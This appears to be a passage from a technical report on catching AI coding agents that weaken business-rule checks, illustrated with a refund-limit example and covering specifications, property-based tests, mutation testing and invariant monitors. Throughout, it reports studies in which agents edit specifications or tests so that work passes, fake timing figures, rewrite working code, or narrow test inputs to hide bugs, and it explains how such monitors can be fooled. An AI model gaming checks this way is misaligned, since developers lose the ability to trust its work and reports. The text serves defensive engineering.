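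The refund limit would probably be one of the rules that only produce warnings, because whether a refund is too large depends on what the code means. Someone could restate part of the limit as a structural rule, like the earlier one about `pay_out`, and that rule could block a change.

Another approach is to derive the rules from bad repairs, since experts often recognise that a repair is wrong before anyone has written down the rule it breaks. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose keeping each such case. A person approves the correct result and the narrowest general rule that explains it. The rule goes into a written description of the program's policy, and selected cases become automatic tests linked to their rules.

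In the refund example, the test could be the 5,000-dollar one shown above, and the linked rule would be that the limit applies to the converted value. Without the rule, an agent could pass the test by adding an exception for dollars and leave refunds in yen unlimited. The next agent or reviewer can read the rule to see what the test is meant to protect.

Castle and Rubeck tried writing the rules down for an invented application, using one small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A program that the agent rebuilt from the written rules handled 17 of 21 unseen cases correctly, compared with 14 for one that only had to pass the stored examples. A difference of three cases in a single experiment is weak evidence, and they don't claim it shows their method is better.

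### If nobody wrote the rule down

A specification can only protect the rules it contains, and instruction files seldom include the relevant ones. Voria and colleagues cite a survey of about 2,300 such files, which found that 14.5% mention security.

This objection is weaker for existing checks than for missing ones, because an existing check records a rule in code. A company could have an agent list every amount, permission and invariant that the program enforces, then ask the people responsible for refunds or accounts to confirm the list. Alves's catalogue of 160 rules in the shopping-mall software shows that this is feasible for part of a large program, at least for someone who knows the program well. The company should make the list before agents start changing the code, because a list made afterwards would record any weakened checks as the rules.

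Omitted checks leave no such record, so the company depends on someone remembering the rule or on learning it from a mistake, as in Castle and Rubeck's method.

### If the rule is wrong or out of date

Agents tend to follow written rules even when the rules are out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction file contradicted the existing code, for example on how to store amounts of money, and asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to add features. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file, except on money, where it followed it less than half the time. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

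As a remedy, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation and asking the agent to report each inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

Giving the code precedence is risky for a business rule. If an agent has already weakened the refund limit, the sentence would lead the next agent to follow the weakened code instead of the correct rule. Xu and Wu distinguish rules that an agent should obey from descriptions of the code that it can verify, and a refund limit is a rule. The request to report inconsistencies is useful for both rules and descriptions. Both agents complied with it in all 160 runs, and their reports would let a person decide whether the rule or the code is wrong.

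Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined 184 instruction-file rules on which parts of a program may import which others. The code already violated 33 of the rules when they were written, and it kept violating nearly all of those 33. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. A company that starts enforcing its written rules should therefore expect violations in old code, and should decide which rules it still wants before asking an agent to fix the violations.

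### If the agent can edit the specification

An agent that can't satisfy a rule may change the rule. *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design* (2026) describes agents that had to design systems within fixed limits. An agent built on Qwen-Max produced a design that took 170 milliseconds to respond when the limit was 100, then replaced the timings with numbers that added up to exactly 100. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the service requirement. Both models are old, but *ImpossibleBench* found that newer ones have edited tests to make them pass.

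The remedy is to give the rules a different owner from the code. The shop would keep its rules and contracts, along with their tests, in a separate folder that the agent can read but not change. Someone from finance would have to approve any edit to the refund rules. The program that enforces the rules would run on a server outside the agent's control and use the approved version, not the copy in the agent's proposed change. It would also have to reject code that switches off a verifier.

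Several of the projects above partly work this way. Wynter made the rule files read-only for the agents. Sharma recommends guarding instruction files as strictly as the files that control a project's automated builds. In Castle and Rubeck's method, an agent that lacks clear permission to change a policy must leave the files unchanged and ask.

Read-only rules don't prevent an agent from writing special cases into the program, as some agents did in *ImpossibleBench*. A contract is harder to satisfy this way because it covers every input, not just a few examples.

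Separate ownership also slows down legitimate changes. If the finance department decides to raise the approval threshold from 500 to 5,000 euros, a developer can't have an agent change the number and finish the ticket until someone has changed the rule. The company also has to keep track of who owns each rule.

Delays matter most in an emergency. When Meiklejohn's app went blank during a concert, the repair would have taken about ten minutes to pass the safeguards. Meiklejohn bypassed them and restored an older version directly through the hosting service. A company needs such an emergency route but should reserve it for people, since agents in the office scenarios often misused the one they had.

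Enforcement costs money and causes failures of its own. In Wynter's experiment, the search for deleted files raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study that logged 118 agent failures, reports that one safeguard repeated a false alarm weeks later. It also lists failures caused by the fixes, including one involving a background timer meant to keep agents from editing outdated files.

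## Can property-based testing catch it?

Property-based testing would catch the agent's edit in the refund example after a few generated inputs, if somebody has stated the rule correctly and the inputs include refunds in foreign currencies. Agents can write such tests, and the better ones expose about four in five planted bugs when the documentation describes the correct behaviour. But tests that models derive from faulty code more often enforce the faulty behaviour than expose it. Most of the evidence comes from software libraries, databases and compilers, and very little from business rules.

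### From one example to many

An ordinary test checks one example that somebody chose. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general rule, called a property, and a generator that produces random inputs of the right kind. A tool then runs the program on many of these inputs and checks the property each time. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. Hypothesis does the same for Python and tries 100 inputs per test by default.

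Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the idea in a formula. For a program f and a property P, the test approximates the claim

for every valid input x, P(x, f(x)) is true.

Property-based testing checks the claim only approximately because it samples the inputs, whereas the verifier in the previous section covers all of them. Unlike the verifier, though, it works on ordinary code that nobody has prepared for a proof.

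For the refund limit, a test in the style of Hypothesis could look like this:

```python
@given(paid=integers(1, 1000), amount=integers(1, 10000),
       currency=sampled_from(["EUR", "USD"]))
def test_refund_never_exceeds_payment(paid, amount, currency):
    order = Order(paid=paid, currency="EUR")
    try:
        refund(order, amount, currency)
    except RefundRefused:
        return
    assert convert(amount, currency, "EUR") <= paid
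```

The lines starting with `@given` are the generator, and the last line is the property. A refusal always passes, because the property only restricts payouts.

Suppose the first failure on the agent's version is a 4,817-dollar refund on a 640-euro order. Hypothesis shrinks the failure by trying simpler inputs and keeping those that still fail. In whole currency units, it ends with a 2-dollar refund on a 1-euro order. Two dollars are worth 1.82 euros, which is more than the order, while one dollar is worth 0.91 euros and passes. A developer who sees this example can tell that the failure depends on the currency rather than the size of the refund.

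A function that refuses every refund would also pass this test, so a second property should require the program to pay any refund worth no more than the payment. The shop's original code fails this second property, and the smallest failing case is an 11-dollar refund on a 10-euro order. With both properties, the agent would have had feedback on the rule as well as the feature.

### Inputs that never reach the hole

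If the shop's generator produces only dollar orders with dollar refunds, the currencies always match. The agent's version therefore always makes the comparison, and the test passes no matter how long it runs.

If the generator can reach the hole, the chance of finding it depends on the number of runs. Let p be the probability that one random input exposes the hole. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

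1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the test above, nearly half of the inputs expose the hole if the generator draws all values evenly. But suppose the shop accepts 50 currencies and the agent exempted only one. Then p is about 0.02, and 100 runs have about an 87% chance of finding the hole. If the exemption also applies to only one of 100 product types, p falls to 0.0002 and the chance falls to about 2%. Getting back to 87% would take roughly 10,000 runs.

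Random inputs will almost never trigger some exemptions. In the first section's example, an agent let requests skip a check if their source was `support_tool`. A generator that produces random text for the source will almost never produce that string. The programmer has to supply the list of real sources, which requires knowing that the source might matter.

### Running totals and strangers

The invariant on total refunds needs a different kind of input. Suppose an agent removes the rule that allows only one refund per order. Two refunds of 60 euros on a 100-euro order each stay within the limit, but together they exceed it. To find this, the generator has to produce a sequence of actions, and the test has to check the invariant after each one:

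```python
@given(paid=integers(1, 1000), amounts=lists(integers(1, 1000)))
def test_total_never_exceeds_payment(paid, amounts):
    order = Order(paid=paid, currency="EUR")
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            refund(order, amount, "EUR")
        except RefundRefused:
            pass
        assert total_paid_out(order) <= paid
```

Here shrinking removes unnecessary steps as well as reducing the numbers. The smallest failure is a 1-euro order with two refunds of 1 euro each. A fuller test would mix in other actions, such as cancelling the order or exchanging an item.

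To check permissions, the test generates an invoice, its owner and a stranger, then sends the same request as each user. The owner's request must succeed and the stranger's must fail. Without the owner's request, an unrelated error, such as a wrong invoice number, could look like a refusal. The generator also must not pick a stranger who is allowed to see the invoice, such as one of the company's accountants. This test would expose the flaw in MITRE's invoice program.

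### Tests that agents write

Programmers use property-based tests less than ordinary tests, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Language models may help. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examine 100 Python packages. For each part of a package, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and judged whether each failure was a real bug.

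It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the fifth that a model had ranked lowest, reviewed 50 of the rest, and judged 56% of those to be valid. At that rate, a valid bug cost just under $10. They reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who merged three patches. One of the five was a function that sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended because of differences between calendars. A model can easily make the same kind of mistake about a company's refund policy.

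Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 65 as new and rejected three. Other people had independently reported another 44, and the rest awaited an answer. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The others were wrong results, which is encouraging because a weakened check also produces a wrong result rather than a crash.

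The agent relied heavily on documentation, though, which supplied the properties for 78% of its tests, while only 14% came from code. PostgreSQL has a detailed public manual, but a company's refund program may have none. The agent also had trouble testing behaviour that a program didn't reveal. For example, the job scheduler cronie doesn't report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote exactly 1,000 and then added the line. An error would show that cronie had read it as a setting. Refund tests rarely need such tricks, but they should check the payment records instead of relying on the program's reply.

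In both studies, nobody knew how many bugs the agent had missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests still passed, generic random inputs hardly ever triggered the bugs, and the documentation described the correct behaviour. The bugs closely resemble a weakened check whose rule is still documented, although the libraries handle things like dates and data formats rather than business rules.

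When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but only 39.3% when simply asked to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after one bug. A company that wants its rules tested should therefore ask for tests of the whole specification. Eight models found, on average, 51% of the bugs that involved several calls and 66% of those with a single condition, which suggests that agents will miss broken running totals more often than broken single limits.

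The misses resemble the two problems with the refund generator. In a sample of failed attempts with property-based tests, 31% used a range of values that didn't include the trigger. In another 31%, the agent had excluded the very inputs that trigger the bug, using a Hypothesis command called `assume` that discards unwanted inputs. In the refund test, it would take one line:

```diff
+ assume(currency == "EUR")
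```

The property still reads "a refund never exceeds the payment", but the test no longer tries any dollars.

An agent has a legitimate reason to add such lines, since some failures come from inputs the program was never meant to handle. In both Maaz's and Naziri's studies, the agent had to revise tests after false alarms and was instructed to leave out valid inputs rather than include invalid ones. In one of Naziri's sessions, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the calls that had caused it. If a coding agent is trying to finish a feature, the revised test will pass and such a report may go unread.

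### Properties from written requirements

Some development tools now derive properties from the requirements that a developer writes before the code. Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, does this, and its *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives an example. When a user of a car-sales app marks a car as a favourite, the car must appear in that user's list. Kiro turns this requirement into a property about any user and any car, generates a test, and links the test to the requirement.

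In the refund example, the property would have the advantage of coming from the shop's rule, not from the agent's version of the function. But the tests are optional by default, so the agent can finish a feature without running them. When a test fails, the developer and the agent can change the program, the test or the requirement. Any of the three can be right, since rules do change, but loosening the test is the same shortcut as loosening the check. So it matters who may edit the rules, as with any other specification.

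Kiro warns that a property can pass while the program misbehaves if the property is too weak or states the wrong rule. It publishes no figures on how often its generated properties are right. *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes one success, in which the tool found a flaw in how a program stored access keys. The flaw could let a user's text overwrite part of a JavaScript object, though Kiro judged that nobody could exploit it. The same flaw would be a mistake in any company's program, so the case doesn't show that the tool can handle a company's own rules.

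### Results on business rules

The closest work on business rules tests AI customer-service agents rather than code that agents write. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model collected rules from the agents' instructions, descriptions of their tools and general knowledge of the trade. It then rewrote each rule in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this must follow". For every rule, the software set up the situation, had a simulated customer talk to the agent, and checked what the agent did.

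This produced 551 testable rules. The agents violated 89 of them when built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when built on Qwen-3.8-Flash, several times as many as the three comparison methods found together. In one case, a customer named Alice asked for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent added the bag and charged Bob's credit card. The instructions required the agent to identify the user, but no document stated that this user had to own the reservation.

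Only AgenTest exposed violations that involved another customer's data, because such a test needs a second customer, which someone has to add. The paired-user property for invoices has the same requirement. The rules the model inferred also covered running totals, such as the number of compensation certificates a customer is given for the same incident.

About 60% of the runs with a violation left no trace of it in the final data. An agent that skips a required confirmation, for example, may leave the same booking as one that asks first. Refund code is easier to test in this respect because an excessive payout does leave a record. Quan and colleagues built each scenario around one rule and varied how the simulated customer behaved, rather than relying on random inputs. Without those variations, the tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash found six violations instead of 89. The study therefore supports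 having models turn business rules into tests, but it doesn't show how well randomly generated inputs would find a flaw in a program.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) gave five models a plain-language requirement without the code and had them write a program that determines the correct result. Four of the models produced results that agreed better with the requirement than with the real program. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, was 89% accurate against the requirement and 86% against the program. The study covers ten bugs in a Java text-handling library, which isn't business logic in the usual sense, and the models are old. It therefore only weakly supports the sensible precaution of letting a model write the tests from the rule before it sees the code.

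### Deleting each check in turn

A passing test is reassuring only if it would have failed on a bad program. Mutation testing tests this by deliberately breaking the code. For business-logic checks, the simplest way is to delete one check, run all the tests, restore the check, and repeat with the next. If every test still passes after a deletion, an agent could delete the same check without failing a test. A company can find these unprotected checks before it gives an agent any tickets.

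If the refund shop only tried deleting the check, it would have too much confidence in its tests. The table shows whether the shop's two tests, or the property test with 100 inputs, detect three kinds of damage to the correct function.

| Damage to the correct function | The shop's two tests | Property test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the comparison | Noticed | Noticed |
| Exempt foreign currencies | Missed | Noticed |
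| Raise the limit to 120% of the payment | Missed | Noticed about two times in three |

The shop's own tests detect only the deletion, so a useful set of damaged versions should include other forms of weakening, such as exceptions, higher thresholds and ignored errors. The last row assumes that the generator draws amounts evenly between 1 and 10,000, so only about 1% of the inputs fall between 100% and 120% of the payment. Drawing more amounts close to the limit would raise that share.

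Mutation testing is slow. With 200 checks and a ten-minute test suite, deleting each check in turn and rerunning the suite takes about 33 hours on one machine. Some deletions that pass the tests are harmless. If the database enforces the same limit as the program, deleting the program's check changes nothing a test could detect, and a person has to recognise this.

The mutation score is the share of damaged versions that the tests detect. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) used it to compare human-written and model-written properties for 11 small blockchain programs. The human-written properties scored higher than the best model's on nine of the 11, but they never scored above 81%, so they missed at least 19% of the damaged versions of every program. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are far behind current ones.

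OmniCode, the benchmark whose definition of a bad patch appears in the first section, applies a similar idea to ordinary tests. An agent reads a bug report and writes tests that must pass on the correct fix and fail on every plausible wrong fix provided for that bug. The best score in any of three programming languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. If the tests had only needed to pass on the correct fix, it would have scored 43.8%. Qwen3-32B would have scored 22.7% on C++ instead of 4.5%, so four out of five of its tests that passed on the correct fix also passed on at least one wrong fix.

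Sonwane and colleagues limited each attempt to $2, which mostly disadvantaged the more expensive models, and newer agents would probably do better. The gap between the two scoring methods matters more than the scores, because an agent that writes both a fix and a test for it can easily produce a test that would also accept a wrong fix.

### Comparing the new version with another one

If no one has written down the refund rule, a test can compare the program with another version of it. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* describes a way to do this for bug fixes, using the version from before the fix. The tool first describes a condition that covers exactly the inputs on which the old program misbehaves. One property states what the fixed program should do on those inputs, and a "preservation property" requires it to behave like the old program on all others. Hypothesis generates inputs to check both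 properties.

On the refund ticket, C could be "a foreign refund that the program refuses although it is worth no more than the payment". The 5,000-dollar refund isn't in C, and the old code refuses it while the agent's version pays it. If the generator produces such a refund, the preservation test fails and exposes the edit, even if no one had thought of the hole.

The result depends on defining C correctly. If an agent describes the bug as "refunds in foreign currencies fail", C includes the 5,000-dollar refund, and the preservation test no longer covers it. If C includes only wrongly refused refunds, the preservation test rejects the right fix, because that fix refuses some excessive euro refunds on dollar orders that the old code paid. Someone who knows the rule has to recognise that paying those refunds was a second bug. Kiro shows the developer its proposed condition before it writes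 any code, so the developer can notice the problem then. Kiro illustrates the method with two bugs but gives no success rate.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, tested how much such comparisons reveal. They asked 11 agents to fix 213 security holes in C and C++ programs, having prepared a correct patch for each. They then generated harmless inputs, ran the agent's version and the correct version on each, and compared the final outputs. They also ran further attacks and the projects' own tests.

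On average, 83.1% of the agents' patches stopped the original attack, but only 45.3% passed all validation. Without the comparison of outputs, the second figure would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers examined all 18 patches by OpenAI's Codex that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. Fifteen changed the program in the wrong place, and three added checks so broad that they rejected valid inputs. Other validation methods caught cruder patches. For example, an agent called Buttercup stopped an attack on a network-analysis program by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

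In this study, "harmless" means only that an input doesn't cause a memory error. A 5,000-dollar refund is harmless by that definition, so comparing the agent's patch with a correct one would expose the agent's as soon as such a refund was tested. But a company that already had the correct patch wouldn't need the agent's. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing with the unpatched program instead, and acknowledge that this can't account for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose. Even when the correct patch was used for comparison, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every test left part of the cause unfixed.

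### Tests drawn from weakened code

All these methods need a source for the correct behaviour. If the only source is code that an agent has already weakened, the tests will pass. A model that reads the agent's refund function might propose the property "a refund in the order's own currency never exceeds the payment". The function satisfies this property, so the test will pass however many inputs it generates.

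In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens with ordinary generated tests. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave each faulty change to a model, which wrote tests for it. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

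Part of the cause is that test generators usually run each new test on the current code and revise or discard it if it fails. But a test that reveals a fault has to fail on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them, so a typical tool would have retained even fewer useful ones.

These were scientific libraries with artificial faults, and the tests weren't property-based. A property that comes from documentation avoids the problem, and most of the properties in Naziri's study came from documentation. If a rule, such as an approval threshold, exists only in the code, the company needs a version of the code from before the edit.

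Tests that enforce a fault can also outlast the session that produced them. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still accepted only the faulty behaviour. For the shop, such a test might request a 5,000-dollar refund on a 100-euro order and require the payout to succeed. If somebody later restores the limit, the test fails. An agent asked to fix the failing test is then in the same situation as at the start of the refund ticket, where a check keeps the test suite from passing.

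## Can monitoring invariants in a running system catch it?

Monitoring invariants can catch a weakened limit on amounts if someone has stated the rule and the coding agent can't change it. Unlike generated tests, which run before release, monitoring checks the requests that customers send. In the refund example, a database rule would block the first excessive refund, while a daily comparison of refunds with payments would detect it up to a day later. Permission rules are harder to monitor because stored data often don't show who requested a change.

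None of the studies below tested whether a monitor would detect a check that a coding agent had removed. The evidence comes from thefts on blockchains, flaws in Python programs and a few reports from payment companies.

### Rules in the database

The strictest place for an invariant is the database. Suppose the shop's table of orders has one column for what the customer paid and another for the total refunded so far, both in the order's currency. A constraint is a condition that the database tests at every write:

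```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  ADD CONSTRAINT refund_limit CHECK (refunded <= paid);
```

When the agent's version approves a 5,000-dollar refund on the 100-euro order, `pay_out` tries to add about 4,545 euros to `refunded`, and the database rejects the write. It would also reject the write if the agent had deleted the check, ignored its error or built a new page that skips it, as long as the new code records its refunds in this table. The constraint also covers the running total, so if someone removes the rule that allows only one refund per order, the database still rejects the second of two 60-euro refunds on that order.

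This works only if the program records the refund before it sends the money, because rejecting a database row doesn't reverse a bank transfer. The recorded value also has to be right. If an agent makes `pay_out` record zero for every refund in a foreign currency, those refunds will satisfy the condition however much money the program sends.

A uniqueness constraint can enforce rules that allow an action only once. Gomes's *The Stripe Credit Ledger* describes a table of customer credits in which each payment's identifier may appear only once per type of movement. If the payment provider sends the same message twice, the second one adds no credit. The shop could enforce its rule of one refund per order by requiring each order number to be unique in its refunds table.

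Row-level access rules can enforce permissions in a similar way. In PostgreSQL, for example, a company can restrict queries to rows that belong to the current user. MITRE's invoice program would then get no result for another user's invoice, even though its code never checks ownership. This works only if the program passes the correct user identity to the database and does not log in as the table's owner, whom PostgreSQL exempts from these rules by default.

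### Assertions at the moment of writing

Some rules need information that a simple constraint can't reach, such as an exchange rate. The program can test these rules itself, just before it writes:

```python
def pay_out(order, amount, currency):
    value = convert(amount, currency, order.currency)
    if order.refunded + value > order.paid:
        raise InvariantBroken("refunds exceed the payment")
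    record_refund(order, value)
    send_money(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

This deliberately repeats the limit in `refund`, so if an agent weakens the first comparison, the second still applies. But both comparisons are in the code base, so the same agent can edit both. The second also stops the program with an error, the same behavior that led the agent to edit the first.

Many payment systems check one invariant at every write, the double-entry bookkeeping rule that debits must equal credits. *Payment Ledger Design for Billing Systems*, by the payment services company Dodo Payments, recommends rejecting any entry that doesn't balance, so that repeated or half-finished entries aren't recorded. But this rule wouldn't catch the agent's edit. The shop's account goes down by 4,545 euros and the customer's goes up by the same amount, so the books balance. The rule detects money that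 appears or vanishes in the records, but it doesn't detect payments that the company should have refused.

### Stream monitors and reconciliation

A stream monitor is a separate program that reads each event shortly after it happens. For the shop, it would read every payout, look up the order, and raise an alarm if total refunds exceed the payment. It can have its own copy of the rule and run on a server that the coding agent can't reach. If the monitor fails, the shop can still pay refunds. But it can detect a bad payout only after the shop has made it.

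Reconciliation regularly compares two records of the same money, usually the company's books and the bank's statement. An ordinary reconciliation can find payouts that the program recorded wrongly, such as foreign refunds entered as zero, but it would miss the 5,000-dollar refund because both records contain it. To catch that refund, the shop would also have to compare each order's refunds with its payment.

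A shortfall of this kind exposed a fault at Revolut, a financial technology company. According to The Irish Times' *Revolut’s US payment flaws allowed thieves to steal €18.2m* (2023), which carries a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, Revolut's American system wrongly refunded some purchases that the payment network had declined. The fault first appeared in late 2021. In early 2022, criminal groups began encouraging people to attempt expensive purchases that would fail, then withdraw the refunds from cash machines. Revolut's own systems missed the fraud, which surfaced when a partner bank reported holding less cash than expected. Revolut closed the flaw around spring 2022, after losing about $23 million, of which it recovered roughly $3 million.

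Nothing in the report suggests that AI was involved or that anyone had removed a check. But the customers in these cases had paid nothing, so their refunds would have violated the invariant "total refunds never exceed the amount paid". Checking it before recording each refund could probably have blocked the first false one.

The finance company Parafin found smaller faults by running two ledgers side by side. Parafin's *From early‑stage shortcuts to a ledger of record* explains that the company recorded every movement of money in both, while customers still saw balances from the old one. Parafin logged each difference, which exposed subtle errors in the old calculations, including some in rare refund cases. A company could do the same when a coding agent rewrites its refund code, by sending real requests to both versions, letting only the old one pay, and examining every refund on which they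 disagree.

### The cost of delay

Suppose that customers discover the hole in the refund code and make 40 wrongful refunds an hour, worth 50 dollars each. The shop loses

40 × 50 = 2,000 dollars an hour,

or 48,000 dollars before a reconciliation 24 hours later. A constraint at the write refuses the first of these refunds. The table also shows the loss if payouts continue for two hours after the alarm, while somebody finds the cause.

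| Safeguard | Loss when the alarm comes | Loss two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint or assertion at the write | 0 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Stream monitor, after five minutes | about 170 dollars | about 4,170 dollars |
| Hourly reconciliation | 2,000 dollars | 6,000 dollars |
| Daily reconciliation | 48,000 dollars | 52,000 dollars |

These are worst cases. If the hole opens at a random time of day, the next daily reconciliation comes 12 hours later on average, after an average loss of $24,000.

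With a stream monitor, almost all of the loss occurs between detecting the problem and correcting it. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes, but correcting it took five days. So a fast monitor is of limited use unless it can pause refunds itself or reach someone who can.

### Hand-written rules against real thefts

Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, are a good place to test invariants. Past transactions are public, so researchers can replay them. If a contract's check fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so even a check at the end of a function can prevent a loss.

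*Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding one condition to a smart contract could have stopped real attacks on the Ethereum blockchain. For each attack, two researchers independently spent up to eight hours writing a condition, using published analyses and a working copy of the exploit. They then added it to the contract and replayed the attack. The resulting benchmark contains 28 attacks that had caused more than $1 billion in losses, and the conditions stopped all of them.

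The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers included an attack in the benchmark only if they had found a condition that stopped it. They failed to find one for another 25 attacks. They also knew how each attack worked, whereas a company has to write its rules before anyone attacks.

The conditions are still informative because several resemble ordinary business rules. One lets a user withdraw a deposit only once, and another requires a function's caller to own the tokens it destroys. The largest loss, about $900 million at BeautyChain in 2018, involved an amount check that tested a miscalculated total. A function multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each, then checked that the sender had enough tokens to cover the result. An attacker requested 2²⁵⁵ tokens for each of two recipients. The total, 2²⁵⁶, was just too large for the program to store,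 so it wrapped around to zero and the check passed. The added condition rejects amounts large enough to cause this. Since the study starts from the contracts that attackers found, it doesn't show whether a missing check had ever existed.

Bobadilla and colleagues looked for false alarms by replaying 108,637 earlier transactions on the hardened contracts. Only 1,526 (1.4%) turned out differently, but this average is misleading because two busy contracts supplied 93% of the transactions and only four of the changed outcomes. In the other contracts with a usable history, about 19% of the transactions had a different outcome.

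Some of the changes were desirable, because the new conditions also stopped earlier attacks. But 969 of the 1,526 were legitimate uses that a badly written rule had blocked, going by the main reason the researchers gave for each contract. At the investment service Yearn, the new rule let only the governing account call one function. It blocked 88 of 93 past calls, all from a bot doing routine work. At Inverse Finance, a rule rejected prices more than 10% away from a reference value, which also blocked legitimate price requests during ordinary market swings. Both rules had the right purpose, but the people who wrote them didn't know enough about normal use.

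### Rules inferred from past runs

If nobody has written the rules down, software can try to infer them from what the program has done. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) introduced this approach, which the tool Daikon uses. The goal was to keep programmers from accidentally breaking assumptions the program depends on.

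The tool records the values of variables at the start and end of each function. It then tests candidate statements, such as "x is constant", "x is between a and b" or "x is never greater than y", and discards a candidate as soon as one run contradicts it. For some of the remaining candidates, it estimates whether the pattern could be a coincidence.

The invariants a tool finds depend on the runs it observes. Ernst and colleagues ran a textbook program that adds up a list of numbers on 100 random lists. The tool found the conditions given in the textbook, but also reported that a list always had between 7 and 13 elements, which was true only because the researchers had generated lists of those lengths. With more varied lists, the output came close to the textbook's conditions.

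Such a tool could infer from a year of correct refunds that a refund's value never exceeds the payment. Suppose the agent's edit then goes live and somebody gets 5,000 dollars back on a 100-euro order. If the shop repeats the inference on runs that include this refund, the tool discards the correct rule, because one run contradicts it. A tool that can express conditions might instead infer that refunds *in the order's own currency* never exceed the payment. The weakened code applies the same rule, so a monitor enforcing it would accept every later refund in another currency.

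The tool infers the wrong rule only after someone has exploited the hole, because until then the runs contain no excessive foreign refund. Older runs may also contain excessive refunds, since the shop's original code could pay 110 euros on a 110-dollar order. A single refund of that kind would make the tool discard the correct rule. As with a list of existing checks, a company should therefore infer the rules before agents start changing the code, and it shouldn't let the tool update them automatically.

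Chen, Liu and colleagues tested inferred rules on 27 real exploits in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024). Their tool, Trace2Inv, generates rules from 23 templates, such as a maximum withdrawal or a list of permitted callers. They used the first 70% of each contract's history to set the specific limits and lists, and tested the resulting rules on the rest. The most effective single template blocked 18 exploits, and combinations of templates blocked up to 23. One combination blocked about three-quarters of the exploits with a false-alarm rate below 0.28%.

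These results are much better than those of the three automatic tools that Bobadilla and colleagues tested, which reproduced only two of the 28 hand-written conditions. But the tests differ, because Bobadilla and colleagues counted a tool's condition only if it matched the hand-written one, even if it would also have stopped the attack. Trace2Inv only had to block the attack, and it often did so because the attack was unusual. In a $33.8 million theft from the investment service Harvest Finance, for example, the attacker withdrew more money and used more computation than anyone had before.

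A monitor that looks for unusual refunds can miss ones that break the refund limit. A 5,000-euro refund may stand out in a shop that sells 100-euro goods, but a 60-euro refund on a 40-euro order doesn't. A limit on unusually large payments also encourages people to split them. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because legitimate users could avoid 80% of the false alarms from certain templates by splitting large transactions. A fraudulent customer could do the same with refunds unless the monitor also checks the total refunded for each order.

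Like Daikon, Trace2Inv is vulnerable to contaminated runs. It drops some rules after a single violation and sets many limits at the highest and lowest values in the history. If the history includes the 5,000-dollar refund, the limit on refunds rises to at least 5,000 dollars. For two templates, Trace2Inv ignores extreme values, which would help with a single wrongful refund but much less once wrongful refunds were common enough to look normal.

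### Developers' annotations

People can also write the rules directly into the code as annotations, which a separate monitor then enforces. Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*, built such a system for Python. One kind of annotation marks a place that the program must not reach under a given condition. In the refund example, it could come just before the payout:

```python
EXECUTION.BLOCK(convert(amount, currency, order.currency) > order.paid)
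pay_out(order, amount, currency)
```

Other annotations restrict which files a program may open, who may read a variable, or where a password may end up.

Anota monitors a program while it runs, but the researchers used it for testing rather than in production. They paired it with a fuzzer, a tool that sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs. When an input breaks a rule, Anota crashes the program so that the fuzzer can detect the violation. On four practice applications with 35 known flaws, the fuzzer found none by itself and all 35 with Anota.

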